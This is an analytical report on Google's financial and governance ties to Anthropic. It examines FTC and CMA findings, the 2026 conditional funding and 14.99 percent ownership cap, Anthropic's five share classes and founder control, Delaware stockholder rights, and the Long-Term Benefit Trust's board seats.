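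| Kind of right | What the FTC staff found | Whether it applies to Google and Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultation | Executives of at least one cloud company may consult with or advise the developer | Yes: the CMA describes such a right |
| Information | Cloud companies received technical details of models, financial data and plans for future computing needs, to varying degrees | Unknown: the staff did not name the partnerships |
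| Exclusivity and equal treatment | Some developers must favor their partner's cloud, or offer it models as good as those they sell directly | The CMA calls Google's supply and distribution terms non-exclusive; a duty of equal treatment is possible |
| Control | Seats on a developer's board can give a cloud company influence | No: Google has no board seat |

The staff wrote that consultation rights and advance notice of decisions might give cloud companies a way to influence developers. They added that companies had used these rights to varying extents, and that some rights could affect a developer's daily operations more than others. This is compatible with the CMA's view, because a right can offer a route to influence that its holder has not used or that is too weak to matter by itself.

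In describing its negotiations with an AI developer, one cloud company said its "core ask" was to get new models and updates at the same time as the developer's own customers. It also sought the same features and equal treatment in pricing and marketing. A developer that accepted such terms could still delay a model for everyone, but not for that cloud company alone.

The FTC study makes the CMA's description of the shared information as "predominantly technical" less reassuring. At least one partnership allowed the companies to place employees inside each other's teams. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on knowledge about technology and intellectual property. Another cloud company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. At least one company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

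An engineer who reserves chips for a training run learns roughly how large the run is and when it should finish. A supplier that also develops models could use this information to estimate a competitor's launch date. The FTC staff did not report that Google had done this to Anthropic. But a regulator looking for attempts to steer Anthropic's policy could easily classify meetings where this information is shared as harmless technical contact.

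The study mentions Google and Anthropic together mainly when it repeats press reports. Google had invested or promised $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, or at least $1.18 for every dollar from Google. The staff call this circular spending because part of the investor's money returns to it as revenue. This arrangement reduces the investor's risk and makes the developer a long-term customer. The size of the commitment is not evidence that Google used it to influence decisions at Anthropic.

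### Warnings and objections

The FTC staff identified three areas to watch. The partnerships could make computing power and skilled staff harder for other developers to obtain. They could make it more expensive for a developer to change cloud companies, because of the spending commitments and because software written for one type of chip may not run on another. They also give cloud companies sensitive information that those companies could use in competing products. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency, said in a press release that such partnerships can "create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs, and reveal sensitive information."

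For Anthropic's independence, the difficulty of changing suppliers matters most. If leaving a supplier would take a year and interrupt service to customers, a developer's managers have a reason to avoid conflict with that supplier, even when the contract gives the supplier no say in their decisions. The staff could not estimate how large this effect was at any of the developers.

Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the findings but objected to this part of the report. Ferguson (2025) called the warnings speculation in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Holyoak joined. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves, and advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism."

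Ferguson was right that the study could not measure harm, as the staff had written. They had not gathered the evidence from other companies in the market needed to judge the effects on competition. But his objection does not affect the report's description of the contracts, which he thought valuable. He also wanted the agency to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt a competitive threat. Google's position at Anthropic raises that concern directly, because Claude competes with Gemini.

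Ferguson became chairman of the FTC three days later, when the administration changed. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) treated the report and the commissioners' statements together as a guide to later enforcement, and highlighted the findings on the power of cloud companies.

*FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, from the Lexington Institute, a think tank, was harsher, arguing that the agency had spent a year looking for harm and found nothing disturbing. The staff had not set out to decide whether anyone had broken the law, so the lack of an accusation is weak evidence that the partnerships are harmless. Still, the critics have a point that bears on Anthropic, because the orders had asked about influence over product launches and the published report gives no example of an investor making a developer change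 a release decision. There may be one in the redacted parts.

### Later reviews and the fate of the side letter

In January 2026 the CMA's case page still listed nothing after the decision of November 2024. Other European authorities had taken an interest earlier. The European Commission was looking at agreements between large digital companies and AI developers in January 2024, according to FTC staff, and a month later the French competition authority opened an inquiry that covered investments such as Google's in Anthropic. The Justice Department dropped its demand for a sale in the American search case, which produced no finding that could confirm or contradict the CMA's.

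The partnership has grown a great deal since the CMA examined it, most visibly through the funding commitment reported in Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Google is now larger than those to Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic still has several suppliers and many investors, so the CMA's main reasons have not disappeared. But the CMA's evidence on Anthropic's computing suppliers came from 2023, when the sums were far smaller.

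Anthropic is also no longer too small for British merger law. PPC Land, where Rijo writes, put Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. If only 1 percent of that came from Britain, its British revenue for the half-year would be about £120 million, above the revenue threshold, which Parliament has since raised to £100 million. A new review would therefore depend almost entirely on whether Google had gained material influence. The CMA would also need a new event to review, such as a further investment that increased Google's influence. It would normally have four months to act after learning the main facts.

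The CMA may be reluctant to open such a review. The British government has asked it to favor growth and investment and to focus on harm to British consumers and businesses. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Competition Update* describes the CMA as stepping back from global deals. If it opens no new case, that may reflect these priorities as much as any view of Google's influence.

It is also unclear whether Google still has its consultation right. The model management rights letter expires when a company sells shares to the public, so a similar clause in Google's side letter would end the right once Anthropic did so. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits Anthropic filed for the listing includes no Google side letter, but it does include an investors' rights agreement and several financing agreements with Google and others. Any of these could contain a similar right, and Anthropic blacked out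 large parts of its commercial agreements before filing them.

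## The 2026 funding agreement and its 14.99 percent limit

One of the financing agreements that Anthropic filed for its listing covers most of the money Google promised the company in April 2026. Google committed $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met certain conditions. The total of up to $40 billion is more than ten times what Google had invested by March 2025.

The companies agreed on some of the terms before the public announcement. Fortune (2026) dates the announcement to the week before April 30, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) dates the agreement behind Google's later share purchase at the listing to March. Google's parent also already had a new $30 billion funding commitment on its books on March 31.

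### The form of the money

Google invested the first $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, so it bought a little under 3 percent of the company. In its first-quarter report, Alphabet (2026) described the other $30 billion as funding through "notes receivable or equity," which Google pays in installments as the recipient reaches "specified operational and financial milestones through 2030." Alphabet did not name the recipient, but the amount and date match the Anthropic deal so closely that it is unlikely to be another company. The contract is a note purchase agreement, in which an investor promises to lend money later by buying the company's notes.

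According to Zinner, $20 billion of the conditional money remained on the eve of the listing, so Google had already invested about $10 billion of it since April. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google also put several billion dollars of its earlier commitment into Anthropic's May funding round. Google's total investment is consistent with this, having risen by roughly $20 billion, from a little over $3 billion by March 2025 to about $23 billion before the listing.

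| Period in 2026 | What Google paid | Conditional money left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | $10 billion at once | $30 billion |
| April to mid-November | About $10 billion | $20 billion |
| November 20 (listing purchase) | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The milestones run to 2030, but a third of the money arrived within seven months. Either Anthropic reached the early targets fast or Google did not insist on them. The first explanation is plausible because Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $17 billion in the third quarter alone, so targets that looked demanding in March may have been easy to meet by September.

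### What the conditions cover

The financial milestones are the revenue targets that Rijo reported. Because Anthropic redacted them, outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to the next tranche. It also redacted several of the prices at which notes convert into shares.

The published descriptions don't tie the money to safety policy, test results or the release of a model. The "operational" milestones in Alphabet's report could include the launch of a new model, but they more likely refer to the amount of computing capacity in use. Amazon's funding for Anthropic depends on units of capacity, and the chipmaker AMD's depends on the delivery and deployment of its chips.

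The redactions probably don't hide a veto over releases. The securities rule that Anthropic relied on lets a company withhold information only if the company treats it as private and it is immaterial, meaning unimportant to an investor's decision. A competitor's right to block Anthropic's main products would be material, and omitting it would expose Anthropic to lawsuits. A milestone that required some new product by a certain date would be easier to present as immaterial.

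A revenue target can still discourage caution, because delaying a release for safety tests can also delay funding. For example, a company might earn $5 billion a month and be due a tranche when its monthly revenue reaches $8 billion. Its monthly revenue grows by $250 million each month with its current models and by $500 million once it releases a new one. If it releases the new model now, it reaches the target in six months. If it first spends three months on safety tests, it reaches the target in seven and a half months, so the tests delay the tranche by six weeks.

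A six-week delay is tolerable for a company with cash in the bank. But if the target had a deadline at month seven, the company would lose the whole tranche. Alphabet gives 2030 as the end of the program but does not say whether each milestone has its own deadline. Whether they do matters more for release decisions than the size of the commitment.

A revenue target like this encourages Anthropic to release models earlier. Google might also want Anthropic to delay a Claude model to protect Gemini, but it can't use a revenue target to ask for that.

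### What the 14.99 percent limit counts

Under the agreement for Google's purchase at the listing, the companies could reduce the number of shares if the full purchase would take Google's ownership over 14.99 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). EconoTimes does not explain which of Google's shares count toward this threshold, or what total they are a percentage of.

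The 14.99 percent limit almost certainly counts Google's entire stake in Anthropic, not only the shares it gets under the 2026 agreement. The full $40 billion would have bought no more than about 11.4 percent of Anthropic at April's valuation of $350 billion, and less than 4 percent at the listing price. A limit on those shares alone would never have applied, and the lawyers would have had no reason to write rules for exceeding it.

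The choice of total makes a real difference to Google's percentage. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes three possible totals from the final prospectus. The smallest leaves out 847 million shares that Anthropic placed in a charitable fund held by its own subsidiary. These shares are legally outstanding, but accountants don't count them. The largest adds shares that Anthropic may have to issue, including those for staff options and Amazon's remaining notes. The table divides the 1.775 billion shares that Google held after the listing by each total. The totals include the 147 million extra shares that the underwriters bought (Anthropic, 2026).

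| Total used | Shares | Google's percentage | New shares Google could buy | Cost at $83 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outstanding for accounting purposes | 12.52 billion | 14.2% | 120 million | $9.9 billion |
| Legally outstanding | 13.37 billion | 13.3% | 269 million | $22.3 billion |
| With all shares Anthropic may have to issue | 18.28 billion | 9.7% | 1.14 billion | $94 billion |

Google has room under the limit for almost exactly the $10 billion left in the agreement if the smallest total is used, but the limit hardly restrains it if the largest is used.

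The new limit is 0.01 percentage points below the older 15 percent cap. That difference is about 1.3 million shares, or $111 million at the offer price, which is small for an agreement of this size. Lawyers probably chose 14.99 percent to stay below the rules that start at 15 percent, including the older cap itself.

It is unclear whether the older cap still exists. Nolan described it as in force in June 2026, but relied on court documents from the search case, which predate the new agreement. If both caps apply, the lower one limits what Google can buy from Anthropic. But a clause that reduces a sale by Anthropic does not by itself stop Google from buying shares from other investors on the Nasdaq. To prevent that, Anthropic would need the older cap or another promise from Google not to exceed a certain stake.

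### How the limit turns shares into debt

When a purchase would exceed the limit, Google still pays the full amount. It receives as many shares as the limit allows and lends Anthropic the rest of the money through a rollover note.

An example with invented figures shows the effect. Anthropic has 17 billion shares outstanding, Google holds 2.5 billion of them (14.7 percent), and Google has agreed to buy $10 billion of new shares at $83 each. That would be about 120 million shares. If x is the number of new shares in billions, the limit requires that

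(2.5 + x) / (17 + x) ≤ 0.1499

which gives x ≤ 0.0568, or about 57 million shares. Google pays about $4.7 billion for these. The other $5.3 billion becomes a loan, and Anthropic still receives $10 billion.

The limit therefore restricts Google's ownership but not its lending. Before the purchase, Google was a shareholder with no vote. It now owns slightly more of Anthropic and is also owed $5.3 billion. If the company fails, lenders are paid before shareholders. A lender can also demand repayment when a loan falls due, while a shareholder has no such right to get its investment back.

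A lower share price makes the debt larger. At $40 a share, Google's 57 million shares would cost $2.3 billion, and the other $7.7 billion of the purchase would become debt. The share price would probably be low when Anthropic was in trouble and needed cash, so the clause would make Google a bigger creditor when creditors have the most influence.

The influence a rollover note would give the lender depends on the note's interest rate and repayment date, and on any promises Anthropic makes to the lender. EconoTimes does not report any of these terms for Google's note. Amazon's rollover notes convert into shares at the end of each quarter when there is room under Amazon's own limit, or must be repaid in cash. If Google's note worked the same way, the debt would shrink whenever Anthropic issued shares to other investors.

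Guarantees are also outside the limit. Google has promised to cover Anthropic's obligations on four data-center leases and related power contracts, and expects to receive about 20 percent of the project in return, according to Quartz (2026). That stake is in the data centers, not in Anthropic, so it does not count toward the 14.99 percent. Google gave only the minimum backing that the lenders required. The guarantee helps Anthropic rent buildings on better terms, but relying on Google's credit rating also gives Anthropic another reason to maintain good relations with Google.

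### Google's purchase at the listing

Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares at the listing price. Anthropic's November 2 filing recorded no decision on the option, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). About two weeks later, the companies had a purchase agreement for 135,135,135 shares. That number assumed a price of $74, the midpoint of Anthropic's price range for the offering, and would have given Google 13.7 percent of the company.

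The final price was $83. At that price $10 billion buys 120,481,927 shares, the number given in the final prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The prospectus also describes the purchase as Google's "exercise in full of its option." The companies therefore did not reduce the purchase, and Google received no rollover note. Its stake was 13.4 percent, or about 13.3 percent after the underwriters bought their extra shares. This was below the earlier projection because Google's $10 billion bought fewer shares at the higher price and Anthropic sold more shares to the public than it had planned.

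Google was well under the threshold on every total in the table, so the clause has not yet had any effect. The purchase shows that Google can put another $10 billion into Anthropic without reaching the limit, but it doesn't show how the two companies would behave if Google reached it.

The purchase also reduced the conditional money by the same amount, from $20 billion to $10 billion, so Anthropic received $10 billion at once without having to meet targets for it. Google chose to make this change and received non-voting shares in return. An investor that saw the milestones as a way to control Anthropic would have had a reason to keep the money conditional.

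This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that Google values the conditions as a means of control. Google may have expected Anthropic to meet the targets anyway. In that case Google had little influence to give up, and it would have wanted its shares before the price rose. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20.

### Whether conditional money gives Google influence

People who worry about this kind of funding are right that it gives Anthropic's managers an incentive to shorten a safety test to avoid losing a tranche, even if no one at Google asks them to. But a revenue target gives Google little control over particular decisions. Anthropic's accounts show whether it has met the target, so Google can't withhold the money because it dislikes something Anthropic did. A condition such as "satisfactory progress" would give Google much more power, because Google would decide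 what was satisfactory. Anthropic would also have strong reasons to want revenue even without Google's money. Its public shareholders, who have no competing model to protect, want that revenue too.

Google would have the most discretion if Anthropic narrowly missed a target. Anthropic's managers would have to ask Google to waive the condition, and Google could agree or refuse. If Anthropic had missed the target because it held back a model, that discussion would be about the decision to hold it back, whatever the contract said. Rijo writes that Google "can tie" the money to targets, which may mean that the targets apply only when Google invokes them. If so, Google would have this discretion over every tranche, not only after a near miss.

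Anthropic can raise money from sources other than Google. The May round raised $65 billion, and its four lead investors, none of them a cloud company, put in more than $2 billion each. The listing and the private share sale alongside it then raised nearly $120 billion before costs, about 8 percent of it from Google. Anthropic estimates that it kept about $117 billion after costs, nearly twelve times the remaining conditional funding from Google.

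Losing a tranche would also cost Anthropic less than the tranche's face value, because the money is a payment for shares or a loan, and Anthropic could sell the same shares to someone else. The loss would be the difference between Google's terms and the next investor's. At the listing there was no difference, because Google paid the same $83 as the public. The redacted conversion prices could make the remaining $10 billion cheaper or more expensive than other funding.

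Some of the alternative funding comes with similar conditions. Amazon had another $15 billion available for Anthropic in mid-year, and AMD still has up to $2.5 billion to invest as Anthropic takes its chips. All seven investors in the private sale supply chips, memory or computing capacity to Anthropic or its industry. The roughly $93 billion of shares sold to the public is better evidence of independence, because those buyers attached no milestones.

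The reply was also weaker in the spring. When Google made its commitment, Anthropic had not yet raised the $65 billion and was seven months from a listing, so the $30 billion was a much larger part of the money it could count on. Any influence from the conditions would have been strongest between April and late May.

The cash will not last indefinitely either. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, which the proceeds of the listing would cover even without any revenue. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and Anthropic can cancel or has yet to finalize only about $214 billion of that. If its growth slowed and investors lost interest in AI companies, Anthropic could spend the $117 billion and find it hard to raise more. Google's last $10 billion would then be valuable again, but slower growth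 would also make it harder to obtain because it depends on Anthropic's revenue.

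## Google's non-voting shares after the November 2026 listing

The shares Google bought at the listing and its older shares are all Class N, which carries no vote on ordinary business and goes mainly to Anthropic's strategic partners. They total about 1.775 billion shares, or 13.3 percent of Anthropic.

Google is unlikely to file an ownership report that updates this figure, because American securities rules require investors to report holdings above 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares but exempt non-voting classes. New figures will probably have to come from the two companies' own reports.

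Google owns slightly more of Anthropic than the company's seven co-founders combined, but the founders have a majority of the general vote and Google has none. Each founder holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), for a total of about 1.68 billion.

### The five share classes

Anthropic separates ownership from votes by issuing five classes of common stock.

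| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | Conversion or end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, staff, founders and other investors | One per share, and 49.9% of the general vote together | Full | Does not convert |
| N | Google, Amazon and other strategic partners, plus Anthropic's own charitable fund | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
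| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Ends after fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | None | No expiry date |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None | Lapses if the holder joins a competitor |

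Anthropic says Class A and Class N shares carry the same rights except for voting and conversion. Zinner reports that the six other companies that bought shares privately at the listing, including Microsoft and Nvidia, also received Class N. Anthropic therefore treats Google like its other large suppliers in this respect, although Google is also a direct competitor.

### What happens when Google sells

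A Class N share generally converts into a Class A share, which carries one vote, when its holder sells or transfers it to an unaffiliated third party. Google can't convert the shares and vote them itself, and moving them to a subsidiary wouldn't give it any votes. But it can create new votes by selling the shares, and it can choose who gets them.

For now, lock-up agreements limit when shareholders may sell. About 303 million Class A and Class N shares will be released from lock-up on December 15, 2026, and more will follow in January and February, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A further 1.7 billion will be released shortly after Anthropic reports its results for 2026, and the rest over the following year. These totals cover both classes and many holders, so they don't show how many of Google's shares will be released on each date.

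The shares from the private sale are also restricted because Anthropic did not register that sale under US securities law. A buyer of unregistered shares must usually wait at least six months before reselling them to the public, unless the company registers the resale. Google can still sell these shares privately to another large investor if its lock-up allows it.

The lock-up limits when Google can sell, but it does not stop Google from later choosing a friendly buyer. The Federal Reserve has dealt with a similar problem at American banks. When an investor sells non-voting bank shares and the sale gives them votes, the Fed generally wants those votes spread widely, either through a public offering or through sales that give no single buyer 2 percent or more of a voting class. Anthropic's summary of Class N includes no such condition, though the summary's use of the word "generally" leaves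 room for exceptions in the charter. It is unclear whether Google's contracts with Anthropic restrict its choice of buyer.

The requirement that the buyer be unaffiliated is a limited safeguard. Under American securities law, two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. An independent company that shared Google's commercial interests would not normally count as an affiliate. If it also promised to vote as Google wished, its status would depend on how the charter defines "affiliate".

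Google would find it hard to sell its whole stake to an ally, because the stake was worth about $147 billion at the offer price and few buyers could pay that much. The sale could not be kept secret, since the buyer would have to disclose its holding and intentions publicly. The buyer would probably also have to notify the antitrust authorities before completing the purchase. Google would be giving up its share of Anthropic's profits in return for the ally's goodwill.

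Google could also get votes by buying Class A shares on the Nasdaq. If no contract prevented this and Google stopped at 14.99 percent of all outstanding shares, it could buy about 229 million shares, which would cost $19 billion at the offer price. These would carry about 3 percent of the Class A votes, or 1.5 percent of the general vote. Google would gain very little influence for that money, and it could no longer say that it holds only non-voting shares.

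### How the founders' share decides a vote

The single Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, however many Class A shares exist. If A is the number of Class A votes, the number of Class F votes is

F = A × 0.501 / 0.499

MarketWatch puts the number of Class A shares after the listing at 7.73 billion, so the founders' one share carries about 7.76 billion votes. The founders' votes increase in proportion when Anthropic issues more Class A shares or when a sale turns Class N shares into Class A.

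A shareholder resolution might ask Anthropic's board to release no new model until outside testers approve it. Google could not propose this resolution itself, because the federal rule on shareholder proposals requires the proposer to hold shares entitled to vote on it. The table shows who could vote on the resolution. In each row, the "other Class A holders" category includes the founders' personal shares.

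| Situation | Founder LLC | Google | Buyers of Google's shares | Other Class A holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 50.1% | 0% | None yet | 49.9% |
| If Google's shares could vote | 50.1% | 9.3% | None yet | 40.6% |
| After Google sells everything | 50.1% | 0% | 9.3% | 40.6% |
| After Google sells and Class F ends | 0% | 0% | 18.7% | 81.3% |

In the first three situations, the founders win even if every other shareholder opposes them. Their personal Class A shares bring their combined total today to about 61 percent. A sale by Google would reduce the percentage held by other Class A investors but not the percentage held by the Founder LLC.

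The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes generally follow the split among Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A deadlock can't happen if all seven founders vote yes or no, but it could if one abstained and the others split three to three.

In a deadlock, shares that Google had sold could decide the result. Suppose 3.6 billion Class A votes favor the resolution and 4.13 billion oppose it. The yes side has 46.6 percent, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion, and the resolution fails. If Google has instead sold its whole stake to one buyer, who votes yes, the yes side has 5.375 billion of 9.505 billion votes, or 56.5 percent, and the resolution passes.

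Even then, the buyer would not control Anthropic's releases. Such a resolution usually only advises the board, and the general vote elects just three of the seven directors, while the Trust elects the other four. Google would need both a friendly buyer and a deadlock among the founders, and it would still not have a board majority.

The founders' advantage could last for decades. A founder leaves the LLC if they quit Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Lichtenberg writes that a founder can give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say. The remaining 2 percent would be about 4.8 million shares, worth roughly $400 million at the offer price.

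Five of the seven co-founders would have to leave before the Class F share began to expire. Reuters, which saw an earlier copy of the filing, describes the minimum as applying to co-founders "or their successors," so replacements could prolong the arrangement. Once the share expired, a single buyer of Google's stake would hold 18.7 percent of the general vote, enough to affect a close election for the three seats. Google would still have no vote on any shares it kept.

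### What Delaware law leaves to a non-voting holder

Delaware law gives all stockholders some rights, whether or not their shares vote.

Class N shares carry no vote except where the law requires one, mainly on certain charter amendments. Class N holders vote as a separate class on any amendment that would harm the class's special rights, and a majority of the class must approve it. For example, Anthropic would need their approval to stop Class N shares from gaining votes when sold, because that change would make the shares less valuable.

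Google holds about 31 percent of Class N, so it can't block such an amendment alone. It could do so together with Amazon, whose 14.6 percent of the company comes to about 1.93 billion shares, or 34 percent of the class. The 847 million Class N shares in Anthropic's charitable fund might not count, since Delaware law generally bars a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary. Excluding them would raise Google and Amazon's combined percentage.

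Delaware's Supreme Court has read this right narrowly. In 2024 it ruled that Fox and Snap did not have to give their non-voting stockholders a class vote on charter amendments that protected officers from some lawsuits. The court held that the ability to sue belongs to stockholders in general and is not a special right of one class. By the same reasoning, Google would probably have no class vote on an amendment that weakened the Trust or rewrote Anthropic's public purpose.

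The class vote could still affect safety policy indirectly. If Anthropic needed Class N holders' consent to change their share terms, Google and Amazon could ask for something in return, such as earlier access to new models. Anthropic could avoid this by not changing those terms. Delaware law also allows companies to change share terms through a merger, which does not trigger the same class vote unless the charter provides one.

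The right to inspect company records may matter more in practice. A stockholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected misconduct, can demand certain documents and ask a court to enforce the demand. In 2025, Delaware limited this right mostly to formal records, which include board minutes and the papers that directors received. If Anthropic's board had discussed a dangerous test result before a release, a stockholder who obtained these records might learn what the directors knew.

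Google would have trouble using inspection to learn about a competitor's plans. It would need a purpose connected to its interests as a stockholder, and finding out about the next Claude launch would not qualify. If it alleged misconduct, it would also need some evidence. A court could restrict who at Google saw the papers. Because the process usually takes months, inspection is more useful for examining a past decision than for changing one still under discussion.

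Google could also sue Anthropic's directors on the company's behalf for breaching their duties. A claim that the board had held back a profitable model too long would probably fail, because Delaware courts rarely overrule an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, and the directors could also cite the company's public purpose. To sue over the duty to balance that purpose against profit, shareholders of a listed company must own at least 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, a threshold Google easily meets.

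A claim that the board had ignored a serious danger would have a better chance. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, and the court held that such a failure could amount to bad faith. The closest equivalent at Anthropic would be a board that never asked for the results of safety tests. The right to bring such a claim is the stockholder right most clearly connected to safety, and it encourages directors to be cautious. Any damages would go to Anthropic, however, so Google would gain only through its stake or through the trouble a lawsuit causes a competitor.

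If another company acquired Anthropic, Google could in some cases reject the price and seek appraisal, in which a court sets the fair value of its shares. Investors in listed shares generally lose this right when the buyer pays in other listed shares. Class N is not listed and probably has few holders, so Google could keep the right even when Class A investors did not. Appraisal would not let Google stop the deal, but the possible cost of revaluing such a large stake could deter a buyer. The right does not affect whether Anthropic can release a model while it remains independent.

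A charter can change some of these rights. It can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, as most large Delaware companies' charters do, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. It can also require stockholders to bring such suits in Delaware. It cannot remove the class vote on harmful changes to a class's special rights.

Google could have given up other rights by contract. Delaware courts have enforced an agreement in which sophisticated investors waived their appraisal rights, and a competitor might reasonably promise not to demand board papers. According to Rijo, Anthropic filed five charter and bylaw documents and an investors' rights agreement with its prospectus. It is unclear whether Google has waived any rights in those documents or in its other contracts.

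### Fewer outside checks on the founders

The structure that keeps Google from voting also leaves other investors with little power over the founders. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing, quoted by Lichtenberg, that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. He adds that the founders, with the employees' support, can overrule the Trust, the only other body that elects directors.

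Outside investors had slightly more formal power before the listing, when holders of voting preferred shares elected a director, as loops describes. Now the Class F and Class A shares together elect every director the Trust does not choose, and the founders have a majority of those votes. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

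The founders can sell or give away shares without necessarily losing voting control. Each has pledged to donate 80 percent of their stake. If all seven did so, they would own about 2.5 percent of Anthropic and still control 50.1 percent of the general vote. Rijo also found two irrevocable proxies among the filed documents that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote the shares of two charities. A charity with such a proxy would receive the financial value of donated shares without control of their votes.

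In the filing, Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." It also warns investors that its governance may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. The company says it has chosen not to develop image and video generators, and offers this as evidence that its leaders will give up revenue. Reuters also points to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities that Anthropic released only to selected users. An Anthropic representative declined to comment to Reuters on the structure.

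These examples suggest that the founders have sometimes accepted commercial costs. But they made those choices before they had the Class F share, so the examples can't show that the founders needed it, or how they will use it under pressure from a much larger company's costs. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with several share classes outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing. That may reassure investors, but share prices don't measure how safe a company's products are.

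The critics are right that ordinary shareholders can no longer remove the founders' directors after a serious mistake, but those shareholders may not have made Anthropic more cautious. Most buy shares to earn money, and they might have objected more to a delayed model than to a risky one. The founders' majority protects Anthropic from that pressure and from a hostile buyer of Google's shares.

But it also makes a few people's opinions more important. Four of the seven founders can decide any general stockholder vote, and several of them run the parts of Anthropic that deal with Google. Tom Brown, who told the court in the search case that losing Google would cause grievous harm, is the company's chief compute officer. If Google wanted influence, it would need to persuade only a few executives who depend on its chips, rather than thousands of shareholders, and the share terms do not prevent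 those conversations.

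## The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the public-benefit duty

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' voting majority does not extend to those seats. If the founders wanted to release a model early to please Google, the Trust's directors could in principle outvote them, but their ability to do so depends on rules that Anthropic kept largely private until October 2026.

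### How the Trust gained its board seats

When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in May 2023, seven months after signing Google's first side letter, it amended its charter to create Class T shares, which only the Trust may hold. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, these shares let the Trust elect and remove directors, and the number it could elect would grow over time and as Anthropic raised money. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

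Zinner reports that the board later grew to seven seats and that the Trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026. On September 17 Anthropic combined the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one. This did not reduce the Trust's power, which comes from the class as a whole, not the number of shares.

The Trust has the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but its appointees have not always held one. The Trust's first director was Jay Kreps, a software executive who joined in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. In 2026 the board gained Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops infers by elimination that it was the Trust. Kreps left in May.

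| Period in 2026 | The Trust's directors | Other directors | Trust's seats among those filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-February to April 14 | Kreps, Hastings, Liddell | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi | 3 of 6 |
| April 14 to May 22 | Kreps, Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan | The same three | 4 of 7 |
| From May 22 | Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan | The same three | 3 of 6 |

The Trust's directors therefore outnumbered the others for less than six weeks. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

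The empty seat matters because, under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. With three directors on each side, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have decided a disputed release himself. The Trust could have prevented this by electing a fourth director.

### Who the trustees are

The Trust has five positions, four of them filled in October. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

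Trustees serve one-year terms, which the Trust can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Three votes are a majority of either the four trustees in office or all five positions, so three trustees can choose the colleagues who will help them elect most of Anthropic's board. Google and other shareholders have no vote on new trustees.

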